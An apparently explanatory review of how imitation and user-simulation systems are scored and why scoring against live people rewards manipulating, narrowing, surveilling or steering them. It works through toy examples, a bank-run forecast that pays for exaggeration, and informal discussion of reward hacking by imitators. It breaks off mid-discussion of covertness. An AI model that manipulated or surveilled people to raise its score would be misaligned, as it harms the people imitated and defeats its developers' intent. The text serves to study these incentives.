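# When a system is scored on imitating a person: incentives to manipulate, alter or probe that person

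## Scoring a system on how well it imitates a person

Imitation learning trains a computer system to behave as a person does, without the developer writing down a goal for it. The developer collects examples of what someone (the imitated person) did, lets the system (the imitator) act in the same kind of situation, and gives it an imitation score that rises as its behaviour gets closer to the example. Researchers have applied the method to robots, video games and shopping websites, and lately to language models that play a customer or a forum commenter.

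The design choices that most affect an imitator's incentives are how the developer computes the score and whether the person's behaviour is recorded before the system starts to act.

### Four kinds of imitation score

The simplest score is the log-probability of the person's recorded action. Suppose a shopper viewing a page of headphones clicked on the price filter. The imitator is given the same page and assigns a probability to each action the shopper might take next. Its score is log p(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action the shopper took. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of about −0.69, 0.05 gives about −3.0, and 1 gives zero, the maximum. Training a model to raise its average score over a file of past actions is called behavioural cloning. If the action is a written message, the model predicts it one word fragment at a time and the log-probabilities are summed, so fine-tuning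 a language model on someone's old messages is behavioural cloning.

Models trained to imitate a person learn the person's style more readily than the substance of what they say. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained such models on people's online comments and found that they matched the tone well, but wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the real commenter.

A similarity score measures how closely the substance of an imitator's answer agrees with what the person actually said or did. A second language model assigns the score, usually from 0 to 1. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) marked guesses about people's next steps on their devices this way in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. In one of their examples, the guess was that the user would open a dashboard of machine-learning experiments and adjust a chart. The user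 opened the dashboard but clicked on a different chart and then switched to another program, and the guess scored 0.6. A guess about music videos scored 0.0 when the user was actually debugging code.

A person could have said many different things, but a similarity score compares the imitator's output only with the one on record. A judge score, also called a discriminator score, doesn't use a single right answer. A judge tries to tell the person's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator scores higher the more often the judge is wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the mechanism with three characters in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post carried on the website Arbital. Hugh is the human expert. Eva learns a classifier that separates Hugh's behaviour from every strategy that Arthur, the learning program, has tried so far. Arthur then searches for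 a new strategy that Eva will classify as Hugh, Eva trains again, and the process repeats. Eva has to remember Arthur's old strategies because otherwise the two could chase each other in circles. Christiano wrote the post to point out how closely his own proposal resembles a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They called the classifier a reward function but stressed that it need not be the reward anyone cares about. In more recent work the judge is often a language model, as in the Turing-RL system from *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

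A judge will use any difference it can find between the person and the system, whether or not it is relevant. In Christiano's example, Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star in a video game, which the program cannot learn to do. Eva, the judge, may decide that whoever collects a star is human. A program trained on that rule will try to collect stars and can end up with very few points, even if it could have played as well as Hugh.

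The remaining kind of score rewards a matching choice. A human labeller looks at a state, such as a web page or a half-finished task, and picks an action. The imitator picks an action in the same state and earns a reward if the two agree. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design with a simulator of online shoppers, but it compares the simulator's actions with logs of real shopping sessions instead of a labeller's choices. The simulator earns 1 if its action matches the shopper's in type and every detail, such as the button clicked or the words typed in the search box, and 0 otherwise.

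All-or-nothing matching favours the most common action over a faithful mixture of actions, which log-probability does not. If a shopper in a given state reads reviews 60 per cent of the time and uses the price filter 40 per cent of the time, an imitator that mixes its choices in the same proportions will agree with the shopper 52 per cent of the time. An imitator that always reads reviews will agree 60 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues worried about a drift towards frequent, simple actions, so they weighted the rewards. In their best configuration, a correct search phrase earned 2,000 points and a correct click on a product's reviews earned 1. That version exactly matched the shopper's next action 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 7.3 per cent for the same model without training. How strict the match should be is an open design question. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human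 Shopping Behavior* (2026) reports that partial credit for related items guided a simulator towards the shopper's intent much better than credit for the exact item alone. Partial credit brings choice matching somewhat closer to scoring by similarity.

### Recorded behaviour and live comparison

A developer can compute any of these scores using the person's recorded past actions, which the imitator cannot change. The developer can also run a live comparison, which scores the imitator against what the person does after the imitator has begun to act.

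Let m(x, a) be how well the imitator's output x matches the person's action a. With recorded behaviour, the score is the average of m(x, a) over a fixed set of situations and actions, so only x changes when the developer tests a different imitator. In a live comparison, by the time the person acts, they may have read the imitator's earlier messages or be working in a document it has edited. Both the situation and the action can then depend on the imitator, so different imitators can be scored on different sets of situations and actions.

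Some early proposals for safe imitation were live in this sense. *Imitation and justification* describes an AI system that normally acts, but on a small random share of occasions only states the move it would make and its justification. A human then supplies their own move and justification, and a distinguisher tries to tell which is which. Because the system acts in the human's world on all other occasions, the human who gives an example has lived through the results of those actions.

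The formula alone does not show which source a developer is using. Shaikh and colleagues call their score a temporal reward because the developer can wait and see what the user does next. But the results they report come from about 360,000 actions in phone recordings that 20 people made in March and April 2021. The actions to be predicted were already recorded, so no prediction could alter them.

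### Why imitation looked safe

The usual worry about a powerful AI system is that it will pursue its goal in a way that nobody foresaw or wants. Imitation seemed to remove the source of this worry. In *Against mimicry*, an Arbital post from around 2016, Christiano considered a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it.

Christiano thought the idea more sensible than it first appears, and he replied to two obvious objections. The first is that a human is never in the AI's situation, so there is nothing to predict. He proposed that the user operate the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the format the AI will use, and that the predictor learn from that. The second is that humans are bad at many of the jobs people want machines to do. For these, he suggested imitating a human who has AI help. For example, a person directs one system that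 handles basic movements, and the record of their joint work trains a second system to string the movements together. If each generation helps produce the demonstrations for the next, the imitator could exceed human level.

The copycat was attractive because it came with a guarantee that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." The system will not hatch an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. Christiano regarded this protection as exceptionally simple and robust, and easy to understand. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds that all of the optimisation takes place in Hugh's decision-making, so a carefully engineered catastrophe seems much less likely. If Eva is clever enough to recognise a catastrophic action, she can also treat it as a sign that Arthur, not Hugh, was responsible, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it.

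Christiano nonetheless judged the plan seriously flawed, because if a machine cannot copy a person exactly, the best imitation it can produce may be a bad one. His example is a block-stacking robot that can reproduce the human's failures more exactly than the successes. Others have remained more hopeful, including Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who have made a safety case for imitation. The dispute is partly about what the guarantee covers. It holds for a perfect copy, but training a system on an imitation score produces one that does well on the score. The guarantee applies to that system only to the extent that copying the person is the way to score well.

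### The user simulators of 2026

The copycat was a thought experiment about future machines. Ten years on, imitating individual people is ordinary engineering, under the name of user simulation.

Wu and colleagues built HumanLM to predict how an audience will react to something before the audience sees it. A policymaker could test a policy on simulated citizens, or a writer could test an article on simulated readers. The training data are public and consist of comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit threads about family quarrels and other personal problems, political blog responses on Medium, conversations with chatbots, and the Enron email archive. They cover about 26,000 users and 216,000 responses.

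HumanLM is rewarded both for writing responses similar to a real person's and for describing a state of mind consistent with them. It learns to give this description before it responds, along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. A description might be "empathy towards victims". A language model compares several attempts side by side and scores each description from 0 to 1 for consistency with what the real person wrote. It also scores complete responses. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more probable. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 on agreement with the real responses, compared with around 10 for the untrained model.

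Wu and colleagues also tested the system on 111 live participants. Each wrote a reply to a Reddit post, then saw three simulated replies and rated them. HumanLM's reply was rated most similar to the participant's own 41.4 per cent of the time. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate a finished model, not to train it. Because the participants wrote their replies first, the simulated replies could not have influenced what they wrote.

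MIMESIS, developed largely at Meta (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), serves a different purpose. Companies want to train AI agents, such as customer-service assistants, through long conversations with users, but real users are expensive. An ordinary chatbot can play the user, but it is too agreeable. Phan and colleagues found that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent completed its tasks on a standard benchmark 63.6 per cent of the time with real people, and between 82 and 85 per cent of the time when a leading commercial model played the user. An agent trained with such agreeable simulated users will be poorly prepared for real ones.

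Training MIMESIS takes three steps, and the score changes between them. The model first learns to predict the human's next utterance in recorded conversations with assistants, which is behavioural cloning. It then trains on a smaller collection in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so that it learns to produce a private thought before a public sentence. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning on a mixture of simulation tasks, each with its own reward. One task rewards 13 habits the developers had identified in real users, such as gradually changing their requirements or declining to answer a clarifying question. The reward depends on whether the habit appears, whether it comes at a sensible moment, how natural it sounds and whether it fits the facts of the case. This is further from an imitation score than the other steps, because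 it rewards behaviour the developers chose rather than agreement with one individual. Phan and colleagues then freeze the simulator and train agents against it. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role.

Both systems therefore imitate people from existing records. HumanLM's output cannot change what an Enron employee has already told a colleague. MIMESIS does hold conversations during training, but in the task built around the 13 habits, it talks to a frozen support program.

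### Systems that learn from live users

The research system closest to a live imitator is powerNAP, a demonstration that Shaikh and colleagues released as an offshoot of the phone study. It continuously watches a person's computer use, predicts what the person will do next, trains on what the person then does, and discards the data. By itself, it mostly observes. They also released a separate demonstration called SleepWalk, an assistant that takes such predictions and carries them out through a program that can operate a computer. Combining the two would produce a system that learns to predict a person while changing the screen in front of that person.

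Cursor Tab, a feature of a commercial code editor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it, and the programmer can accept it with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from programmers' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing no suggestion scores 0. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version to users and collects the data for the next training step within two hours.

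These users are certainly live, but the reward depends on whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, so it is not quite a measure of whether the model predicted what they would have typed unprompted. Acceptance reflects both how well the model guessed and how willing the programmer is to go along. Jain reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Better judgement about when not to make a suggestion could explain the whole increase, so it is not evidence that anyone's coding habits changed.

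Some people are easier to copy than others, independent of anything an imitator does. When Shaikh and colleagues used the same method to train a separate model for each of their 20 phone users, average similarity ranged from 0.30 for one user to 0.46 for two others. One of those two used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Even an off-the-shelf model with no training on that person scored 0.40, compared with its average of 0.26 across all 20 users.

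An imitation score depends on what the imitator does and what the person does. If the person is still acting while the imitator acts, the imitator may be able to change the person's behavior as well as its own.

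## Why changing the person can raise the score

### Entropy and divergence

The log-probability score separates neatly into a part that depends on the imitator's skill and a part that depends only on the person. Reversing its sign gives the log loss, for which lower is better. Suppose a person in a given situation takes each action a with probability p(a), while the imitator predicts q(a). The expected log loss averages −log q(a) over the person's actions, and adding and subtracting log p(a) splits it in two:

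expected log loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The term H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a) is the entropy of the person's behaviour. It measures how unpredictable the person is to someone who already knows every probability. The term D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) is the divergence between the person and the imitator, the extra loss from the imitator's wrong probabilities. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

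If a shopper reads reviews 60 per cent of the time and uses the price filter 40 per cent of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.673 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An imitator that predicts 80/20 has an expected loss of 0.778 nats, of which 0.105 is divergence. More training can remove the divergence, but it can't bring the loss below 0.673, because the rest comes from the variation in the shopper's own choices.

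With recorded behaviour, p cannot change, so learning can lower only the divergence. In a live comparison, the imitator can also lower the entropy, H, by making the shopper's habits more regular, which reduces the lowest loss that any imitator could reach. H is the entropy that remains given everything the imitator can observe, so it also falls if the imitator finds out more about the person without changing them.

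### A person who chooses between A and B

Suppose a person chooses A or B each round, picking each option half the time. The imitator also chooses, and scores 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Its expected score can't exceed 0.5 a round, because whichever option it picks, the person picks the other half the time.

Now suppose the imitator can use one round to influence the person. It scores 0 in that round, but the person chooses A 90 per cent of the time from then on. The imitator can then pick A every time and score 0.9 a round on average. It gives up an expected 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.4 in every later round. With one later round, its expected total is 0.9 instead of 1.0. With two it is 1.8 instead of 1.5, and with ten it is 9.0 instead of 5.5.

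Many learning systems discount later scores, multiplying a score k rounds away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Over an endless series of rounds, copying without influence totals 0.5/(1 − γ), and influencing first totals 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Influence is therefore better when γ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. If there are only two later rounds, γ has to be above about 0.72. At γ = 0 only the current round counts, so copying is better because influencing scores 0 there instead of 0.5.

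The same change also helps under log loss, lowering the best expected loss from 0.693 nats a round to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368. How soon this makes up for the act of influencing the person depends on how much loss the act adds. Suppose the imitator influences the person by showing them a false forecast, a 99 per cent chance of A, in a round when they are still choosing A half the time. The expected loss in that round is 2.308 nats, about 1.6 more than with an honest forecast, and the lower losses afterwards make up for this by the fifth later round.

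An act that left the person choosing B 90 per cent of the time would raise the score by the same amount. The imitator has an incentive to make the person more predictable, whichever option they settle on and whether or not the change is good for them. An imitator that helped an indecisive person find out what they like could earn the same score as one that deceived them.

### An exchange about imitation and reward hacking

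*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, rates methods for making AI systems safe by how likely a system is to exploit weaknesses in the other systems that help to train or check it. Imitation learning has one of the lower risk ratings, low to medium, while training on a learned model of human preferences is rated high. According to the post, an imitator is only under pressure to match a set of demonstrations, so the nearest thing to reward hacking would be overfitting, or learning the quirks of those particular examples, which is fairly harmless.

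Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, replied that this might not hold if an agent could act in the world while still learning to imitate. It could hack its reward by accepting a worse imitation score in the short term while it installed extensive surveillance or made people easier to predict, so that it could imitate them more accurately later. This is the same trade-off as in the A/B example, but it adds surveillance as a second way to lower the entropy. Filan still thought the post was probably right that imitation was less risky than the alternatives.

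The answer he received distinguished three cases. The first is behavioural cloning on a fixed dataset, which does not reward the strategy. Installing cameras would worsen the score because humans don't normally do it, and changing people wouldn't help because the demonstrations date from before the change. In the second case, a system could still use the strategy if it had picked up a goal of its own during training, such as doing what humans are doing at the moment it acts. The third is reinforcement learning with a reward for choosing the same action as a human labeller in the same state, where the reward itself favours the strategy. An agent would have trouble finding the strategy by trial and error, but quite probably could if it understood its own situation.

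The exchange consists of a few informal comments and includes no experiment, but its third case is close to real designs. If the developers of Customer-R1, the shopping simulator, replaced its logs of past sessions with a shopper who could see what the simulator does, the third case would apply without any change to the reward formula.

### What a perfect imitator can still gain

A perfect imitator has zero divergence, so its entire log loss is the person's entropy. It can't reduce that loss by copying better, only by learning more about the person or changing them. Log loss therefore gives even a perfect imitator an incentive to influence people, and influence accounts for more of the remaining gains as an imitator gets better.

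Exact matching has the same property. The best possible match rate is the probability of the person's most common action, so even an imitator that knows all the probabilities gains if that action becomes more common. It is also easier to get a high similarity score when there are fewer things the person might say.

With a judge score, a perfect imitator cannot raise its score by changing the person. Suppose a judge sees a single choice between A and B, which is equally likely to have come from the person or the imitator. If the person and the imitator each pick A half the time, the judge can only guess and will be right half the time. If they each pick A 90 per cent of the time, the judge is still right half the time, so the imitator has the maximum score in both cases.

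An imperfect imitator can score better if the person changes. Suppose the imitator can only pick A, while the person picks A and B equally often. The judge can attribute every B to the person and every A to the imitator, and will be right 75 per cent of the time. If the person starts picking A 90 per cent of the time, the judge will be right only 55 per cent of the time. Similarly, in Christiano's video-game example, a program that can't collect the star would be harder to detect if Hugh stopped collecting it.

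| Score and imitator | Person at 50/50 | Person at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, perfect imitator (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Exact match, best possible imitator (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Judge's accuracy, perfect imitator (lower is better) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy, imitator that always picks A (lower is better) | 75% | 55% |

A judge score can also reward making someone less predictable. Suppose an imitator can only choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. A judge trying to tell the person from the imitator by a single choice would be right 70 per cent of the time if the person picked A 90 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time if the person came to pick A and B equally often. The score therefore rewards bringing the person's behaviour closer to what the imitator can already produce. Some of this incentive will remain because no imitator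 of a real person is perfect.

The decomposition suggests scoring only the divergence and leaving out the entropy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a version of this works when forecasts affect the outcome. Standard scoring rules generally fail to draw out correct forecasts in that setting, but scoring with an unbiased estimate of the divergence succeeds. A correct forecast has zero divergence whether the outcome is nearly certain or a coin toss, so a forecaster who can already forecast correctly gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable.

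### Proper scoring rules and extreme outcomes

The preference for predictable people isn't specific to the log score, which is one of many proper scoring rules. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best by reporting its true beliefs. If every other report does worse, the rule is strictly proper. Like the log score, the quadratic score is strictly proper, and it is equivalent to the Brier score that weather forecasters use.

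All of these rules tend to give honest forecasters higher scores when the outcome is closer to certain. For a fixed report about a yes-or-no event, the expected score is a weighted average of the scores for "yes" and "no", so it changes along a straight line as the true probability changes. Each possible report has its own line. An honest forecaster gets the best available expected score at every true probability, so its expected score follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects 0.5 when the chances are 50/50, 0.82 when they are 90/10 and 1 when the outcome is certain.

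If the forecaster can't affect the outcome, this is harmless, since some questions are just harder than others. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters who can affect the outcome. In their model, an expert reports a probability p, and the event then has probability f(p), which may depend on the report. The report is honest if f(p) = p, meaning it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They call such a report a fixed point.

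Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, so the prediction affects the outcome. With the function they chose to relate the forecast to the probability of a run, the honest reports are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The log scores are −0.325, −0.673 and −0.325, so the system does worst with the 60 per cent forecast, although it is just as true as the others. The system scores the same with the 10 per cent forecast, when the bank will probably survive, as with the 90 per cent forecast, when it will probably fail. The researchers also prove more generally that an honest report that lies between two others never scores highest under a strictly proper rule.

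The system can score even higher by being dishonest. With their function and the log score, it gets the highest expected score, −0.252, by reporting a probability of about 97 per cent, which raises the actual probability of a run to about 94 per cent. A system that maximized this score would exaggerate the danger and help to cause the run, even though a forecast of 10 per cent would have been accurate and probably left the bank standing.

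Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem in the bank example arises more widely. For any strictly proper rule, they can construct a case with only one honest report, where a dishonest report scores higher. When they model the public's reaction as a random smooth function, under mild conditions the best report is almost never honest unless it is at the very edge of the possible range. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be with real people.

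They also found that honesty doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome. For events with two outcomes, they could design scoring rules that make the best report as close to honest as they liked, provided there was a limit on how strongly the report could affect the outcome. But if several reports would be honest, the forecaster will still prefer one at an extreme, and can influence the outcome by choosing it.

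An imitator under log loss is a forecaster whose outcome is the person's next action, so it is in much the same position when that person can see or feel the effects of its predictions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar result for a user who consults an expert, finding that strictly proper rules fail to deter the expert from manipulating the outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes the extreme case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." In the terms of the decomposition, a person who can no longer act has an entropy of zero. The arithmetic settles only whether the score would reward killing the person, and whether a system would ever do so is a separate question.

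### What the argument depends on

An AI system may have an incentive to influence people under many goals, not only imitation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if an advanced AI system has any goal that involves dealing with its users, then by default it has an incentive to optimize the users too. For example, a system that follows instructions would probably succeed more often if the instructions were easier. Imitation is an especially direct case because the person's behaviour sets the standard for the score, and the system may be able to affect that behaviour.

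An imitator will change the person to raise its score only if six things are true, and each is open to a serious objection.

1. The score depends on what the person does after the imitator starts to act. For most present systems, HumanLM included, it doesn't. The objection is decisive for any system whose data really are fixed. It is weaker if the developer keeps collecting new behaviour from people who use the system and adds it to the training data.

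2. The imitator's outputs affect the person's behaviour. People have many other influences on them, and one program may hardly matter. If the act in the A/B example moved the person only to 55/45, it would gain 0.05 a round and need eleven later rounds to come out ahead. With an endless series of rounds, the discount factor would have to be above 0.91. Weak influence therefore reduces the incentive a great deal, but a system that works with the same person every day may have thousands of rounds.

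3. Some change within the imitator's reach makes the person easier to match. People don't always respond to pressure by becoming more regular. They may get annoyed, try something new, or do the opposite of a prediction on purpose. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. In a simplified version of their example, no single forecast can be correct. However, the argument requires only that one available change helps. For a person who is evenly divided between two options, any lasting shift in either direction lowers the entropy. Someone who already does the same thing 95 per cent of the time offers much less to gain, and a clumsy attempt at influence could make them less predictable.

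4. Training gives the earlier act credit for the later scores. Many methods don't do this. In ordinary behavioural cloning, each prediction is adjusted only for its own error, and a learner with a discount factor of 0 would never choose the influencing act in the A/B example. This protection fails if influence works within a single step. In the bank example, the report changes the same outcome that determines its score, so there is no delay for a discount factor to act on. Hudson also notes that credit can arrive by other routes, such as economic competition between models. If customers keep the model that has performed best over several months, they are selecting for its long-term effects even if no step of its training looked beyond the next prediction.

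5. The gain is larger than the cost. An influencing act is often something the imitated person would not do, so the imitation score itself discourages it. The person may also drift back to their old habits. In the A/B example, suppose the gain starts at 0.4 and then shrinks by the same proportion each round. Without discounting, the act still pays if more than a fifth of the gain survives from one round to the next, and never pays otherwise. A developer could make the initial penalty larger, but that would not affect influence that looks like ordinary human behaviour. If the person being imitated often asks colleagues to stick to a routine, an imitator can ask them too at no cost to its score.

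6. The system can find the strategy. This may be the hardest condition for a system that learns by trial and error. The influencing act makes the score worse at first, and the total is still behind after one later round. The imitator also has to change its own behaviour to benefit. If it went on choosing A and B evenly after the person had moved to 90/10, it would still match them only half the time, and the act would look like a pure loss. A system that can plan doesn't need to stumble on both steps. If it can predict how the person will react and knows how its score is calculated, it can work out that the combination pays before trying either.

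## Ways of making the person easier to imitate

An imitator can raise its imitation score by making the person easier to copy. It can narrow the range of things the person does, steer them towards things it already copies well, or show them a prediction that they then fulfil. These methods require different things of the imitator.

The shopper in the earlier example reads reviews 60 per cent of the time and uses the price filter 40 per cent of the time. If the imitator always predicts 80/20, its expected log loss changes with the shopper's habits as follows.

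| Shopper's habits | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews 60%, filter 40% | 0.673 | 0.105 | 0.778 |
| Reviews 80%, filter 20% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always reads reviews | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Always uses the filter | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

A shopper who always uses the filter is perfectly regular, but the imitator does worse than before until it learns the new habit, so narrowing is only sure to help an imitator that can adapt. Steering can help one that has stopped learning, provided the person moves toward the choice it already predicts is more likely. Under log loss, the imitator's score keeps improving even when the shopper is pushed past the point where the prediction is accurate. If the shopper skips the filter 80% of the time and the imitator predicts exactly that, its loss would still more than halve if the shopper gave up the filter for good.

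### Narrowing what the person does

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained simulated robots to get a partner to stick to one strategy. They explain the idea with beach volleyball. When a ball drops between two players, each may dive for it or stay back, and a partner who keeps switching between the two is hard to play with. If one player clearly steps away from the ball, the partner learns to dive for it.

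In their algorithm, the partner follows one strategy during each interaction and may change it before the next. The robot never sees the strategy, so it learns to estimate it from the previous interaction. Its reward is

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

where β is a number between 0 and 1. In the version that worked most reliably, the stability reward is −1 if the partner's estimated strategy has changed since the last interaction and 0 if it hasn't.

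In one test, a speaker knew where the robot should go and sent it a coded message. If the robot passed close to the speaker, the speaker kept the same code. Otherwise the speaker picked a new code at random. The robot learned to detour past the speaker, away from its goal, because this kept the code fixed. It earned more on the task than all the alternatives, including a robot that could observe the speaker's current code. When the researchers set β to 1, the robot kept the code fixed and ignored the task.

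This shows that narrowing a partner's behaviour can be worth a short-term loss, but the partners were programs whose rules made it possible to stabilize them, and the researchers wrote the stability reward themselves. In a simpler game, where the robot had to chase a partner between three locations, a robot that could see the partner's strategy did equally well without stabilizing the partner. Narrowing was useful in that game because it made up for not being able to see the strategy.

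### Steering the person towards what the imitator does well

A system can also learn to influence another agent without a separate reward for doing so. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes LILI, an algorithm that learns how another agent's strategy responds to LILI's behaviour and then maximizes LILI's reward over many interactions. According to the paper, this objective "naturally motivates" LILI to influence the other agent.

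In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) tested LILI and a successor, RILI, with real people. In a game of tag on a computer screen, a player chose a hiding place on a circle, and the program moved a dot towards the player's predicted location without access to the real one. The closer the dot finished to the player, the higher the program's reward. This reward resembles a live matching score, but it compares locations instead of actions.

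The dot always started in the upper half of the circle, so hiding places there were easier to reach. Nobody told RILI to push players upwards, but it could raise its long-run reward by doing so. The 22 players played 15,000 rounds against each program. RILI caught them 37 per cent more often than LILI did, and in the last 1,000 rounds they hid in the upper half significantly more often against RILI than against LILI.

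The evidence for steering is weaker than it looks from those totals. The players averaged about 680 rounds against each program, so the last 1,000 rounds probably came from two or three people. The researchers also designed RILI to find influential behaviour. Still, its reward depended only on getting close to people, and it apparently raised that reward partly by changing where they went.

In a second study, 11 participants each played 30 rounds, choosing one of five coloured blocks in every round. A robot arm received a higher reward the closer it came to the chosen block. The researchers added a bonus for the robot when the person chose the block on the far right, which the arm could reach most easily. Participants chose the two end blocks in 41 per cent of their rounds with RILI, close to the 40 per cent expected if they chose all five blocks equally often, so there is no clear sign that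 the bonus affected their choices. They had been told to keep to one pattern, which left little room for the robot to influence them.

LILI reached for the middle block 86.7 per cent of the time, because the middle is a safe guess for a robot that can't tell which block the person wants. People working with LILI chose that block in 33.6 per cent of rounds, compared with 22 per cent with RILI. Two participants had tried to help by choosing whatever the robot chose last, so with LILI they ended up on the middle block too. This kind of steering can happen without any plan by the machine, when a limited imitator repeats itself and a person trying to help copies it.

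### Showing the person a prediction

A prediction can influence someone simply because they know about it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the system had predicted they would take it alone.

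The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. But in the largest experiment, 42 to 45 per cent of people took only Box B when they wrongly thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device had filled the box.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's supposed prediction after each one. One group always saw "Box B only", and the other always saw "both boxes". The predictions' accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people moved towards the prediction they were shown. In the A/B example, by contrast, the imitator had to change its own choices to benefit from its influence on the person.

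Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but some of it has a simpler explanation. The whole increase came from the group whose prediction was always "both boxes". Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to stop. Taking both boxes also paid a dollar more in the other group, but people there didn't shift towards it, so the extra dollar can't fully explain the increase. Those who took box B alone in that group kept winning $3, though, so they had less reason to try something else than people who kept winning nothing.

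The participants saw each prediction only after choosing. An imitator that shows its prediction before the person acts, as Cursor Tab does with a programmer's next edit, can affect the action it is scored on predicting.

### A person who does nothing

A person whose behavior is narrowed as far as possible does nothing. Whether an imitator gains from that depends on how the developer scores inaction. Suppose a person chooses between A and B ten times a day, picking each half the time. The imitator's best expected daily score is −6.93 if the developer adds up log probabilities and 5 if the developer counts exact matches. If the person stops choosing and the developer scores only real choices, both scores become zero, which is the maximum for log probabilities but the minimum for matches.

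The difference arises because log-probabilities are never positive, so each further action by the person either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. A developer can avoid this by averaging the score over the person's actions instead of adding it up. But if inaction counts as something the imitator can copy, an imitator that correctly predicts inaction gets the maximum score under both methods, whether the person is resting, locked out of their computer or dead.

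The same outcome can arise when two systems earn rewards for imitating each other. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) discuss an earlier scheme that rewarded two agents for behaving similarly and for an outside task. They point out that without the outside reward, both agents could get the highest score by doing nothing. This was a remark about the reward's design, not an experimental result.

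In their own simulation, two agents moved around a ring, and each felt a buzz when they crossed. To keep the agents from settling into staying still, the simulation rewarded an agent for waiting while the buzz switched on or off and then reproducing the pattern by moving. It also rewarded an agent for making a pattern that it then observed in return. Two motionless agents earn nothing because they produce no changes in the buzz.

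A person normally earns nothing for being easy to copy, so they don't have that reason to stop acting. If an employer paid them for every match, they would share the imitator's incentive.

### What makes a change a corruption

People change one another all the time, and much of that change is welcome. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the many definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

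A system has an **incentive** to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. One way to find incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If a path runs from the decisions through the person's behaviour to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. Such a path exists when the system is compared with the person live, but not when it is compared with recorded behaviour. A system may not act on an incentive, because its training may be too short or the system too weak.

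Carroll and colleagues say a system has **intent** if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, whether or not it is conscious. They suggest looking at whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change. For instance, experimenters could pair the tag program with players who ignore the dot and see whether it stops making the moves that had drawn earlier players upwards. There is no agreed way to measure intent in systems whose plans, if they have any, are hidden inside a neural network.

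**Covertness** is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees, and coercion if they know but don't agree. The researchers think manipulation probably has to be covert, but they don't say which facts the person must be unaware of. Few people understand how any AI system works, so under a loose standard nearly all AI systems would be covert.

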